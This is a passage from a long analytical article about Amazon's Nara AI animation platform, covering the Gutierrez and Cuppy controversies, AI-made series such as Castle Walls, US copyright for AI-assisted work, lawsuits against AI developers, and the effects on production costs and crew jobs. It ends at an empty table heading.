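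His critics raised several separate objections. They said that developers had trained AI models on artists' work without permission, that studios would use the models to employ fewer animators, that the computing harms the environment, and that the results look bad. Futurism's *Come Again?* argued instead that labour is part of the art because artists put their intentions into the work through it, so a tool that removes the labour leaves the work hollow.

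This last argument is strongest against someone who types a prompt and accepts the result, and weaker against a film such as *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short made at Google DeepMind. Its director, Connie He, said in TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* that her team animated the frames in full and then used a model to add a painted style. Gutierrez presumably had something closer to this in mind, though he did not describe his method in these statements.

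Critics singled Gutierrez out mainly because of his reputation. Many artists thought that if a film-maker like him used the tools, other studios would find it easier to adopt them. Gutierrez thought artists should be involved because the tools were coming anyway and somebody had to show how to use them well. The two sides disagree about how much influence an invited artist has. Gutierrez could probably have decided how his own duck looked and whom he hired, but nothing in Amazon's published terms gave him a say in how the company would use Nara on the next series, so his critics had the stronger argument, at least on what is publicly known.

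Some of the reaction was abusive. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* mentions threats, and TheWrap reports that someone edited Gutierrez's Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout". He also faced pressure from within the profession. Kotaku connected his retreat with a day of "subtweets" (posts aimed at a person without naming them) from the director Guillermo del Toro, who had produced Gutierrez's *The Book of Life*.

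On Friday 29 May Gutierrez announced that he was leaving Amazon's AI programme and would not make the series. He wrote that he had wanted to show artists, "both new and seasoned", driving the technology, and he apologised to those he had upset. Lang, the publisher of Cartoon Brew, noted that Gutierrez had not said specifically what changed his mind. Gutierrez neither retracted his argument that artists should steer AI nor complained about Nara.

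In response, an Amazon spokesperson told Masunaga that the company respected the decision, and praised the creator's talent and "the world he created with 'Punky Duck'". Amazon did not announce a replacement in that statement.

This was the most unfortunate series to lose for anyone who wants to know what Nara can do, because a finished season would have been a decent test of whether an artist with a strong style can keep it on the platform. Masunaga describes the show's look as "stop-motion-style", a look that imitates puppets moved by hand between frames. Viewers expect small jumps in such films, which might have hidden some of a video model's faults. But Gutierrez's designs are crowded with ornament, and he would have noticed if a model had simplified them.

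### Whose cupcake?

Loryn Brantz was never part of the project, so she could not withdraw from it. She created the cupcake, known as Cuppy, while she worked for BuzzFeed. According to Ferguson (2019), in *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed’s ‘Good Advice Cupcake’*, Brantz drew it for a different project, and a colleague, Zee Myers, saw its potential for animation. Brantz later led the Cuppy team. In a staff profile, BuzzFeed Animation Lab's *Animation Creative Director for The Good Advice Cupcake*, she predicted that the character would get "a hit TV show on a streaming platform".

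Brantz responded to the show on Instagram, writing that she was "horrified and disgusted". According to her, BuzzFeed had repeatedly promised never to "do anything with Cuppy without my input", but gave her nothing in writing and told her she would never need it. She then learned from a leak that talks were under way. She says she pleaded with BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, and refused when he tried to get her to sign a confidentiality agreement. She called the series "an assault on artists everywhere" and asked people to boycott BuzzFeed and all animation made with AI.

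BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved to have Brantz on the project, but that she had turned the offer down because she opposed AI in every form. It said that people would do the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a tool. BuzzFeed told Cartoon Brew that this was her right, but that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP that it owns".

These two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Brantz's post concerns a broken promise and a character based on her own personality, while BuzzFeed's answer addresses ownership. BuzzFeed could own the character and still have told Brantz, its creator, that it would ask her first. Its statement neither confirms nor denies that it did. If BuzzFeed had already decided to use AI, offering her a job on the series did not give her the "input" she says it promised.

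The new title doesn't mention good advice, so there was some doubt at first about whether this was the same cupcake. Amazon and BuzzFeed confirmed to WIRED that it was Cuppy, according to IBTimes UK's *'An Assault on Artists'*.

BuzzFeed also compared its use of AI with Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox machines, which it said had made it easier to draw the frames between an animator's main poses ("inbetweening"). In fact, Disney's machines copied finished drawings onto the transparent sheets that went under the camera, a job that inkers had done by tracing. Most of the inkers became unnecessary, but animators and their assistants still drew every frame. A video model produces new frames, so it does work that the Xerox machines left to people. The comparison is unlikely to reassure those who remember what happened to the inkers.

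BuzzFeed had already been in another dispute that spring. A couple of months earlier, Kyra Kupetsky, an animator and voice actor who had adapted Cuppy for the web series, briefly quit her own BuzzFeed show, *Chikn Nuggit*. According to Creative Bloq, she objected to the company's plan to use the show to train AI. It is not known whether BuzzFeed let anyone train a model on the old Cuppy episodes.

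Cheng had told Variety that Amazon's approach was "human-centric". The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* argued that Amazon had abandoned that ideal before the announcement by taking a series whose creator didn't want it made this way. Amazon could reply that BuzzFeed's staff also count as humans, but if the term is meant to reassure artists, they will want to know who gets to decide, and in this case the creator didn't.

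### *Music Hunters* and *Demon Hunters*

People accused *Love, Diana Music Hunters* of copying *KPop Demon Hunters*, the Netflix film that won the year's Oscar for animation. Creative Bloq called the title "unsubtly borrowed" and collected posts from X, including one calling the series a "whitewashed bootleg". Fans joked that HUNTR/X, the film's heroines, should sue Diana in a sequel.

The resemblance is obvious. Both titles end in "Hunters", both stories follow K-pop singers, and in both the music protects people from disaster. The rest of the announced plot is different, with aliens and a space voyage, and Diana was already a children's brand with her own merchandise and videos. It looks like an attempt to attach a familiar character to a successful film, which children's television did long before generative AI. Nobody has shown that a model copied designs or scenes from the film. The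 complaint is about the title and premise, which people presumably chose, so it is a criticism of Amazon's taste more than of Nara.

Creative Bloq also mentions that parents had complained about the bratty behaviour on Diana's channel and the way it made money from a child. A cartoon could ease the second concern a little if the real Diana has to perform less, but it would also give the brand another product to sell.

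At the launch Amazon promised only that the series would premiere on Prime Video "at a future date", as TheWrap put it. After Gutierrez left, an Amazon spokesperson told Masunaga that the company was excited about the work "moving forward", which suggests that it meant to continue with the other two. Between early June 2026, when this was the position, and December, Amazon could have set a date, released a trailer or quietly cancelled the series. A cancellation would be easy to miss because no premiere date had been announced.

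### *Castle Walls* and other AI productions on Prime Video

*Castle Walls*, the Turkish series that reached Prime Video without any known help from Nara, is a historical drama about the legend of Alamut, a mountain fortress in what is now Iran. It came out on 12 August 2026 and has two 15-minute episodes. Ay Yapım's subsidiary AI Yapım made it, and the experienced television writers Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim wrote the script.

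According to the producer's announcement, carried by TodoTV News (2026), AI Yapım trained its video model, AYDNA, only on Ay Yapım's own licensed catalogue. RT en Español's *Estrenan una serie turca creada al 100 % con herramientas de IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster, instead lists commercial tools, including ChatGPT for improving prompts, Midjourney for exploring the look, Runway and Google's Nano Banana for placing the characters, and Veo and Kling for generating video. Neither account mentions Nara. GamesBeat reports a two-year gap between the episodes, which also suggests that AI Yapım made the first one before Amazon had an AI Studios division.

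AI Yapım contrasts its series with AI productions that rely on data "of uncertain provenance". If its crew also used Midjourney, Veo and Kling, that contrast applies to AYDNA but not to the whole series, because other companies trained those models on other data. Even AYDNA may build on another company's model. Four of the eight people behind the fine-tuning experiment that Çatay and Bin Vedat describe are also producers of *Castle Walls*, and that experiment started from Alibaba's Wan2.1, which had already been trained on general footage. It is not known whether AYDNA grew out of that experiment.

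The tuned model produced four-second clips, so a 15-minute episode would need 225. At about three minutes per clip, one processor would need roughly 12 hours to attempt each clip once. The model did poorly with galloping horses and extreme close-ups of faces, which is a problem for a melodrama. People would spend far longer choosing and repairing clips than the computer would spend making them.

As with Amazon's own series, the producer stresses the human contribution, saying that artists drew the characters and places by hand before any AI processing and that human voice artists dubbed every language. RT en Español also says that real actors did the dubbing, but it lists Runway and the voice generator ElevenLabs as tools for voices and dubbing. Perhaps the crew used them for temporary tracks or to adjust recordings.

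The AI-made film Amazon bought from Ay Yapım is called *Çukur: Vartolu* and explores the original series' past, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ ile yapılan Çukur*. Nothing links it to Nara either.

No source says that *The Old Stories: Moses* was made with Nara, but the two are easy to connect because Jon Erwin presented the show at the same conference, in front of Amazon's own LED stage. His company, Innovative Dreams, filmed actors against backdrops that AI generated almost in real time. Erwin said the crew prepared the show in three weeks and shot it in one. AWS works with Innovative Dreams, but Samira Bakhtiar listed that collaboration separately from Nara in the May announcement. *Moses* could still be one of the unnamed live-action productions that Amazon mentioned to job applicants.

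GamesBeat wrongly called *Castle Walls* the world's first entirely AI-created television show. The Indian company Jiostar had already released a full AI-generated season, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, in 2025. AI Yapım makes a narrower claim, about long-form television with a worldwide release on a major platform, though half an hour is short for "long-form" television.

The Indian series also suggests that animators and television audiences may react differently to AI. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who runs generative AI content at Jiostar, admitted to TheWrap that viewers had not liked *Mahabharat* as much as the company hoped, but he said AI was not the reason: "If it's good, they like it." Bugaj has an obvious interest in believing this, and Indian viewers may not be typical of Prime Video's. If he is right, the anger of May 2026 will drive away artists more than subscribers, and Amazon has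 already lost the one animator on its list whose name many people knew.

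## Who owns what is made with it?

BuzzFeed could make a series about Cuppy over Loryn Brantz's objections because it owned the character. If a model had generated the cupcake's design from a written prompt, BuzzFeed might have had no copyright in it. United States copyright covers only what people create, so a studio that uses generative AI has to know, and sometimes prove, which parts of an episode people made. Provenance tracking gives the studio the record it needs to do this.

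In March 2026, Cheng told Axios that Amazon would always use human writers, actors and directors, partly for copyright reasons: "we need to have human inputs in all parts of the creative process." At AI on the Lot, Cheng said Nara tracks human input so that Amazon can copyright the results and make money from them, according to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*.

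The legal test differs slightly from Cheng's version. A film can contain parts that nobody owns and keep its copyright in the rest, so people don't have to contribute to every part. But a person's input counts only if it shapes what the audience sees or hears. Someone who types a request at every step and approves whatever comes back may be the author of very little.

### What a person has to contribute

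*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, Part 2 (2025), by the U.S. Copyright Office, is the fullest official account of the rule. The Office concluded that authors don't lose their rights by using AI as a tool, but that copyright covers only the expression a person controlled. An artist who feeds a drawing into a model keeps the copyright in whatever remains recognisable in the result. Copyright also covers a person's creative changes to a generated picture and creative arrangement of several. Prompts alone don't give the user copyright in the output, at least with current models, because they convey an idea and the model determines how it looks. The Office compared rewriting a prompt to rolling dice again, since it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over them.

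Courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office. But the Office decides what to register, and the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing anyone for copying it. Since 2023, applicants have had to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

In an early decision about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual AI-generated images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). In January 2025 it went further and registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had regenerated one region after another until the parts fitted together. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the parts, which is encouraging for artists who repair shots with masks.

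The best-known court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, is of limited use to a studio because the claimant named a machine as the author, which no studio would do for a series. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a picture it had made on its own. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal without comment on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Thaler had also waived the argument that he was the author himself, as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains.

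Knobbe Martens also writes that the Supreme Court's refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". The refusal sets no precedent, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) points out that the justices can still consider human authorship in a later case. The practical difference is small, since one Copyright Office serves the whole country.

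A federal court in Colorado is considering the harder question of how much prompting makes someone an author. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* sets out Allen's argument that a model is a creative tool like a camera, whose pictures the Supreme Court has protected since the nineteenth century. The Copyright Office answers that copyright covers only the elements a person made. According to Currier (2026), quoting The Fashion Law, the Office would protect an AI picture that a person had refined only if the applicant limited the claim to their own contribution.

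I think the camera comparison is weaker than it first sounds. A photographer chooses the light, the pose and the frame, and the camera records what is there, whereas the same prompt can produce a different picture every time. Allen's best reply is that he kept rejecting pictures until one matched what he had in mind, and judges may accept that as a form of control. The case was undecided in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it, and I have found no later ruling. A win for Allen would make it easier for studios to claim copyright, but a loss would change little for a production whose artists also draw, animate and edit.

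Other countries may apply different copyright rules to work made with AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright protection to a picture that a man had made with Stable Diffusion by adjusting prompts and settings, so Amazon could own part of an episode in China but not in the United States.

### The hen, the street and the fall

The example is again the shot of the hen's fall, assuming that a model generated the street behind her from a prompt. No court has ruled on a shot like this, so the last column applies the Office's reasoning.

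| Part of the shot | How it was made | Does US copyright probably cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hen's appearance | A designer drew her | Yes, as far as the drawing is recognisable in the final picture |
| The street | A model generated it from text | No, unless an artist repainted much of it |
| The poses and timing of the fall | An animator set them | Yes, if they survive in the final picture |
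| The splash and the folds of the coat | The video model added them | No |
| The missing button | An artist painted it back | Probably not by itself, because it is so small |
| The six frames cut from the end | An editor removed them | Hardly by themselves, but the editing of the whole episode is protectable |

If the animator had done nothing and the model had generated the fall from the words "a hen slips in a puddle", copyright would not protect the movement, even if someone then trimmed six frames.

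Amazon would lose little from these gaps in copyright protection. Anyone who pirated the episode would also copy the script, voices, music and hen, and Amazon could sue over those. A rival could extract the street and use it in another cartoon, but few would bother. The risk is more serious for a main character generated entirely by a model, because a toy maker might be able to copy it without infringing any copyright. Trademark law could help with names and logos, but it protects them only as signs of who made a product. A cautious studio should therefore have people draw its characters and keep its most thorough records of that work.

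Human authorship creates a copyright, but contracts usually determine who holds it. An employee's work belongs to the employer by default. A freelancer's contribution to a film also belongs to the company that commissioned it if both sides have signed an agreement that it is a "work made for hire". A model developer's terms may give customers all rights in what they generate, but no contract can create a copyright in a generated street that has no human author.

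### What a record can prove

TV Technology's version of the press release promises "complete provenance tracking for IP protection". Amazon has not published the format of Nara's records, a sample, or a list of what they contain. A useful record would include at least the entries below.

The nearest public standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Software that follows the standard attaches a manifest to a picture or video, listing the files that went into it and how they were edited. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file is altered, and signs the manifest with a digital certificate.

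| Entry | For the hen's fall | What C2PA provides |
|---|---|---|
| Source assets | Dated drawings, the Maya scene, the artists' names and contracts | A list of "ingredients", though normally without contracts |
| Prompts and settings | The text, reference pictures and starting noise | Room for them, but no duty to include them |
| Model and version | The exact model that generated the approved clip | The name of the software and a label for AI-generated material |
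| Human edits | The frames before and after the repair, and who made it | A list of actions such as cropping or painting |
| Approvals | Who chose the fourth version, when, and with what comments | Only as a custom entry |

The two kinds of record are for different readers. A C2PA manifest lets people outside the production check where a finished file came from, and Amazon could attach one to a trailer. A copyright claim also needs the working files, because "painted" in a list of actions could refer to one button or the whole street. Studios would not want to publish those files. The manifest is also easy to lose, since many websites strip it when they convert a video.

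A C2PA signature proves who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its entries are true. If an employee labels a generated street as a painting, the software will sign that label too. Nara could prevent some false entries by automatically recording actions inside Maya or Photoshop, which is probably the strongest argument for building the tracking into the platform instead of asking artists to fill in forms.

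Even a perfect record can only support a claim of authorship, not prove it. A log can show that someone wrote 600 prompts, but whether writing them makes that person an author is the question in Allen's case. Approvals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Copyright Office does not regard choosing one finished picture as creating it.

The record could also hurt its owner in court. If Amazon sued someone for copying the hen, the defendant's lawyers would ask for her history and might find that something Amazon had claimed was drawn came from a prompt. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have faced similar requests in their case against Midjourney. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a judge ordered them to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests.

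### Films Amazon owns, and the people in them

Amazon says it trained its in-house models on its own films and series. Training involves copying, which a film's copyright owner is allowed to do, so the most common complaint against AI developers doesn't apply, but only for material Amazon owns. The MGM library lacks most of the studio's classics, such as *The Wizard of Oz*, because MGM's own films from before 1986 now belong to Warner Bros. Studios also distribute films they have only licensed, and a film they own may contain songs, paintings or stock footage owned by others. Amazon hasn't listed the titles it used. If it started from another developer's general model, as seems likely, the data used to train that model matters too.

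Owning a film also does not mean owning the faces and voices in it. Many American states give people a right of publicity, which lets them object when a company uses their identity commercially without permission. The actors George Wendt and John Ratzenberger relied on it when a company put robots resembling their characters from *Cheers* in airport bars. The company had a licence from Paramount, which owned the characters, but in 1997 a federal appeals court let the actors' claim go ahead because the robots might look like the men themselves. Amazon could face a similar claim if a video model learned from an actor's films and then generated a recognisable double.

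Training on the films is less likely to infringe actors' right of publicity than generating output that resembles them, because the audience never sees the training. An old contract may not cover such output, since few people in 1975 thought of asking actors for permission to generate their likenesses. For new performances, a California law in force since 2025 makes a clause allowing a digital replica unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. Union agreements have their own consent rules. Drawn characters such as Cuppy don't show an actor's face, but their voices can still infringe, because courts have also protected singers against imitators.

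### The developers in court

Nara's outside models carry legal risk. Midjourney and Runway, two of the companies whose tools the *House of David* crew used, are now defendants in copyright suits.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Warner Bros. did the same in September, and all three sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out that these suits concentrate on the pictures people generate, whereas most earlier ones were about training. The studios also complain about training, but focusing on the pictures has an advantage because a jury can see Darth Vader in a clip without understanding how a model works.

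A judge declined to dismiss the studios' copyright suit against MiniMax on 22 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge found it plausible that MiniMax's Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted", because the studios' lawyers had generated samples. MiniMax had also used the studios' characters to advertise what it called a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", which supported the claim that it had encouraged customers to infringe.

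That second claim, contributory infringement, is under dispute in the Midjourney case. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for what their customers copy, and in July Midjourney cited that ruling in asking the judge to drop the claim. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that promote infringement on purpose, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. The motion was pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Amazon could not use Midjourney's defence for its own series, because if a generated villain looked too much like another studio's, Amazon itself would have copied and shown it.

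Owners of YouTube channels have brought a different kind of case, accusing developers of breaking through YouTube's technical protections to download videos. A ruling that training is lawful might therefore not end their suits. This autumn, judges let suits proceed against ByteDance, the developer of Seedance (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*), and Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). Both decisions mean only that the complaints are good enough to continue.

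Amazon is also being sued. GeekWire reports that three YouTube producers accuse it of downloading millions of videos to train Nova Reel, using virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses to avoid being blocked. Amazon declined to comment to GeekWire. It has since asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the allegations "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. No decision has come to light, and nothing public connects Nova Reel with Nara. Still, the phrase "trained on Amazon MGM Studios' existing IP" does not mean that all of Amazon's video models were trained on its own films.

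The same uncertainty applies to image models. In April 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the photo agency Getty Images' claims against Stability AI proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

Many of these cases raise the question of whether training on other people's work is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Two federal judges in San Francisco sided with developers of language models in 2025, though one held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a judge in New York is about to consider the question for OpenAI, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. That case is about text, and a ruling would influence the video cases without deciding them, since a model that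 can draw a famous character on request harms the character's owner more obviously.

Some disputes may end in agreements before a court rules. In August, the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood trade group to which Amazon MGM Studios belongs, signed a copyright pact with ByteDance covering Seedance and its image model Seedream. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that the association had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February.

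None of this makes a studio automatically liable for how a developer trained its model. Disruption to production is more likely, because a developer that loses or settles a lawsuit may have to withdraw the model or block certain requests, perhaps halfway through a season. Some developers promise to pay customers' legal costs, but a small company facing Disney may not have the money. Because Nara can switch models, Amazon is better protected against a withdrawal than a studio that relies on one developer. Amazon could also use its provenance records to identify which finished shots came from the affected model, provided the records name the exact version.

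### Keeping the hen out of other people's models

Studios also have the opposite worry, that an outside developer might train on what they upload. Cheng said in February that protecting intellectual property and making sure other AI models don't absorb AI-created content were essential to the division's work, according to The Independent's *Amazon will use AI to speed up TV and film production*. Amazon has not published the contracts or technical barriers that would guarantee these protections.

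The strongest protection is to run a model on machines its developer cannot access. AWS tells customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that model developers cannot see customers' prompts or results, but Amazon hasn't said whether Nara's video models run there. If a clip has to go to a developer's own servers, Amazon depends on the developer's promise to delete it and not train on it.

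An independent auditor could check such a promise by reading the contracts, tracing where the files went and confirming that the developer deleted them. Amazon could also invent a character with a strange name and a distinctive wing pattern, send pictures of it only to the developer, and ask each later version of the model to draw it. A good likeness would be strong evidence of a breach, but a failure would prove little, because a model can learn from a picture without being able to reproduce it.

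The Midjourney case is an example of a thorough check. PayAuthors reports that an order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train several generations of its models, including captions and metadata, to storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios got this access more than a year after they sued. Amazon would do better to negotiate a right of inspection before it uploads anything, because removing a particular film from a trained model is very difficult.

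Even that would protect a series only until its release. Once the hen is on Prime Video, anyone can record her and train on the recording, and Amazon's contracts with its suppliers don't prevent this. Amazon also has not publicly promised the creators in the fund that it will keep their characters out of its in-house models.

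## Does it make production cheaper, and what happens to jobs?

Copyright law gives Amazon a reason to keep people on its productions, but not to keep as many as before. When Masunaga asked how much AI could cut a show's budget, Cheng estimated that a show could be made for half the usual cost, or even "almost a fifth" of it. By that estimate, a $50 million season would cost about $10 million to $25 million.

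Cheng named no production that had achieved this and gave no budget for comparison, and Amazon has not published an audit. His sentence began "I think we can", so it was a forecast. Amazon should have some actual figures by now, since it wanted Nara's programme manager to "track impact on cost reduction and timeline compression".

Cutting costs to a fifth, Cheng's lower figure, would be hard on an ordinary budget. Suppose 30 per cent of the money goes to the writers, director, cast and composer, whose work Cheng says AI will not replace. Halving the total would mean cutting everything else by 71 per cent, from 70 per cent of the old budget to 20. To reach a fifth, Amazon would have to get everything else for nothing and still spend less on those people. The figure makes more sense for a cartoon without famous voices.

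Nara also costs money to develop and run. If 40 engineers and scientists worked on it at $400,000 a year each, that would come to $16 million a year. This would add more than $5 million to the cost of each series if three were made with Nara that year, or about $500,000 if thirty were. An estimate of what one show costs can easily leave this out.

### What *House of David* cost

The most detailed figures from a real production come from *House of David*, whose crew used separate AI tools before Amazon presented Nara. In the first season, 73 of 850 effects shots involved AI, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, from UBC's Allard School of Law. The second season had 350 to 400, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*.

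According to Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*, Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, said each episode cost less than $5 million, although studios had thought the show would need $12 million to $15 million. If these figures are right, each episode cost roughly a third to two-fifths of the expected budget, which is within Cheng's range. But Jon Erwin declined to disclose the budgets, and the higher figure is the executives' estimate rather than actual spending.

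| Production | AI-assisted shots | What the makers say about cost | What they say about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, season 1 | 73 | Less than one episode of some larger streaming shows | No figure |
| *House of David*, season 2 | 350–400 | Less than $5 million an episode | Battles and crowds in a fraction of the usual time |
| *The Old Stories: Moses* | No figure | Undisclosed | Three episodes shot in one week |

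The AI shots probably explain only part of the saving. The expected budget for the eight episodes exceeded the reported one by at least $56 million, or $140,000 for each of the 400 AI shots. Some spectacular shots cost that much by conventional methods, but it would be a very high average for television. The first season was also cheap, though it had far fewer AI shots. Erwin said the whole season cost less than a single episode of some larger shows, according to Chattaway in *Newsbites*. Either the production saved money in other ways too, or the executives' estimate was too high.

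Erwin also told Wired that he couldn't afford to film some of the second season's battles and locations by conventional means. Without AI, the season might have had smaller battles rather than a bigger budget, so AI can make a show look more expensive without reducing what it costs to make.

The evidence on speed is better. Erwin shot *Moses* with a crew of 100, and the Miami Herald reports that such a production would traditionally have taken six months to prepare. He used Kling and Luma to generate the water for the Red Sea scene, which took less than an hour. He estimates that AI makes this kind of work three to five times faster, at less than 30 per cent of the cost. But he runs Innovative Dreams, an Amazon-backed company that rents out facilities for such productions, so he has an interest in making the savings look large.

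### "Your job totals are actually going to be bigger"

Masunaga pointed out to Cheng that some of the AI productions had crews of just over 100, many fewer than older productions would have needed. Cheng agreed that crews may shrink but argued that the total number of jobs will grow.

The argument for cheaper production is that a series too expensive to approve gives its crew no work. If each series costs a fifth as much, Amazon can approve five for the same money. Each would finish sooner, so people could move on to the next, and experienced artists would become more valuable because they can get good work out of the tools. Erwin applies the same reasoning to the extras whom AI crowds replaced in *Moses*, saying the alternative was not to make *Moses* at all.

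If Amazon spends the same total and the same share of it goes to crews, their combined pay stays the same however many shows the money is divided among. This supports Cheng's argument, though he doesn't mention it, but the argument then depends on whether crews keep that share.

This test uses assumed numbers. An engagement is one person hired for one show. The last column assumes each small show costs a fifth as much as the large one.

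| Productions | Engagements | Paid person-weeks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One show, 300 people for 40 weeks | 300 | 12,000 | 1 |
| Five shows, 100 people for 10 weeks each | 500 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Twelve shows, 100 people for 10 weeks each | 1,200 | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| Five shows, 100 people for 24 weeks each | 500 | 12,000 | 1 |

With five small shows, the number of engagements rises from 300 to 500, as Cheng predicts, but paid work falls by 58 per cent, to 5,000 person-weeks. Over 40 weeks, that would keep 125 people fully employed, compared with 300 on the large show.

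Amazon would have to make twelve small shows to keep the amount of paid work level. At a fifth of the large show's cost each, the twelve would cost 2.4 times as much as the large show. Cheng has promised more shows for the same money, which would pay for five. Five shows could preserve the work if each employed its crew for 24 weeks, but that would give up much of the gain in speed.

Higher pay could make up the difference. The Animation Guild (2026), the union for animation workers in Los Angeles, has posted a contract for Walt Disney Animation Studios with a minimum of $64.93 an hour for an experienced animator, or about $2,600 for a 40-hour week. At that rate, the crew of the large show would earn $31.2 million in total, and the crews of the five small shows would earn $13 million. For total pay to stay level, each person on the small shows would have to earn $6,240 a week. If pay doesn't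 rise, the remaining $18.2 million would go to something else, such as computing or fees for outside AI models.

The crew of *Moses* shot the show in one week, but it has just three episodes, and shooting is only part of the work.

Shorter jobs also mean more gaps. Someone who needs two weeks to find each new job is out of work 17 per cent of the time with ten-week jobs, compared with 5 per cent with 40-week jobs. Eligibility for some benefits depends on total earnings, however many jobs they come from. From July 2027 a writer will need to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the Writers Guild's health plan, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026).

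The result depends on assumptions that Amazon could replace with actual figures. Amazon says it has doubled its investment in cast and crew since buying MGM in 2022. The number of person-weeks worked on one Nara series would be more useful, because spending can rise while fewer people work.

### Soundstages and tax incentives

The argument works better for Los Angeles alone. If Amazon would have filmed the large show in London, a small one in Culver City gives local crews 1,000 person-weeks of work they wouldn't have had. "We don't need to go to London," Cheng told Masunaga, because an AI production can use a soundstage and generate the scenery. *House of David* has already moved in this direction. Its crew at first filmed on location in Greece, but shot parts of the second season in front of an LED wall in Los Angeles.

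Other places would lose that work. The Miami Herald notes that studios have sent much of their rotoscoping to India and other countries with lower wages, so software that automates it would eliminate jobs there before it eliminated many in California. Nara's first series don't support Cheng's case either, because they are cartoons, which don't need soundstages.

At AI on the Lot, Cheng urged the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives", according to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. Hayes quotes him in *Amazon MGM Studios VP Albert Cheng* as saying that existing programmes "tend to be structured around very large productions". Cheng told Masunaga that Amazon had been talking to "a number of bodies" about a change, without naming them, and asked who was going to "take the ball".

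Production incentives usually refund part of what a studio spends locally. A credit worth 25 per cent of wages would pay $7.8 million for the large show in the example and $650,000 for each small one. Both amounts come to $650 per person-week, so such a credit doesn't favour large crews unless it also has a minimum budget or an expensive application process. Lowering those barriers would help small productions whether or not they use AI.

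A credit that also covered AI computing would be harder to justify, because the state would be paying studios partly to replace the local work that such credits are meant to attract. On a Nara production, some of the money would presumably go to AWS. The published accounts of Cheng's remarks don't specify which costs the new incentive should cover.

### The case against

Justine Bateman, a film-maker and prominent critic of AI, told Wired that Hollywood has no shortage of writers, directors or actors for AI to fill. "We have more workers than we have jobs," she said. In her view, the only problem AI solves is that chief executives want wider profit margins.

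Cheng could accept that there are too many workers for the available jobs and answer that cheaper shows would create more jobs. The main disagreement is about what a studio will do with the savings. Amazon has said it wants more series, but it has not committed to a number, and nothing in its public statements stops it from making the same number for less. Its subscribers also have limited time to watch more series.

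Animators worry about losing whole occupations. Shion Takeuchi, who created the Netflix series *Inside Job*, said executives had told her they were experimenting with AI in the hope of "completely automating storyboarding". L'Wren Alexa reports this in *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. Learning to use Nara would do little to help storyboard artists if the new productions don't need storyboard artists.

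The Guild told its angry members that studios would never have accepted a ban on generative AI, and that a ban would have sent the work to people without a union contract. The second reason is convincing for Amazon, which can buy finished AI series from abroad, as it did with *Castle Walls*.

### What the union contracts would require

The unions' current contracts have rules on AI, but it is not publicly known which, if any, cover Nara's animated series. The table gives the main terms for productions they cover.

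| Contract | Runs until | What a Nara production would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
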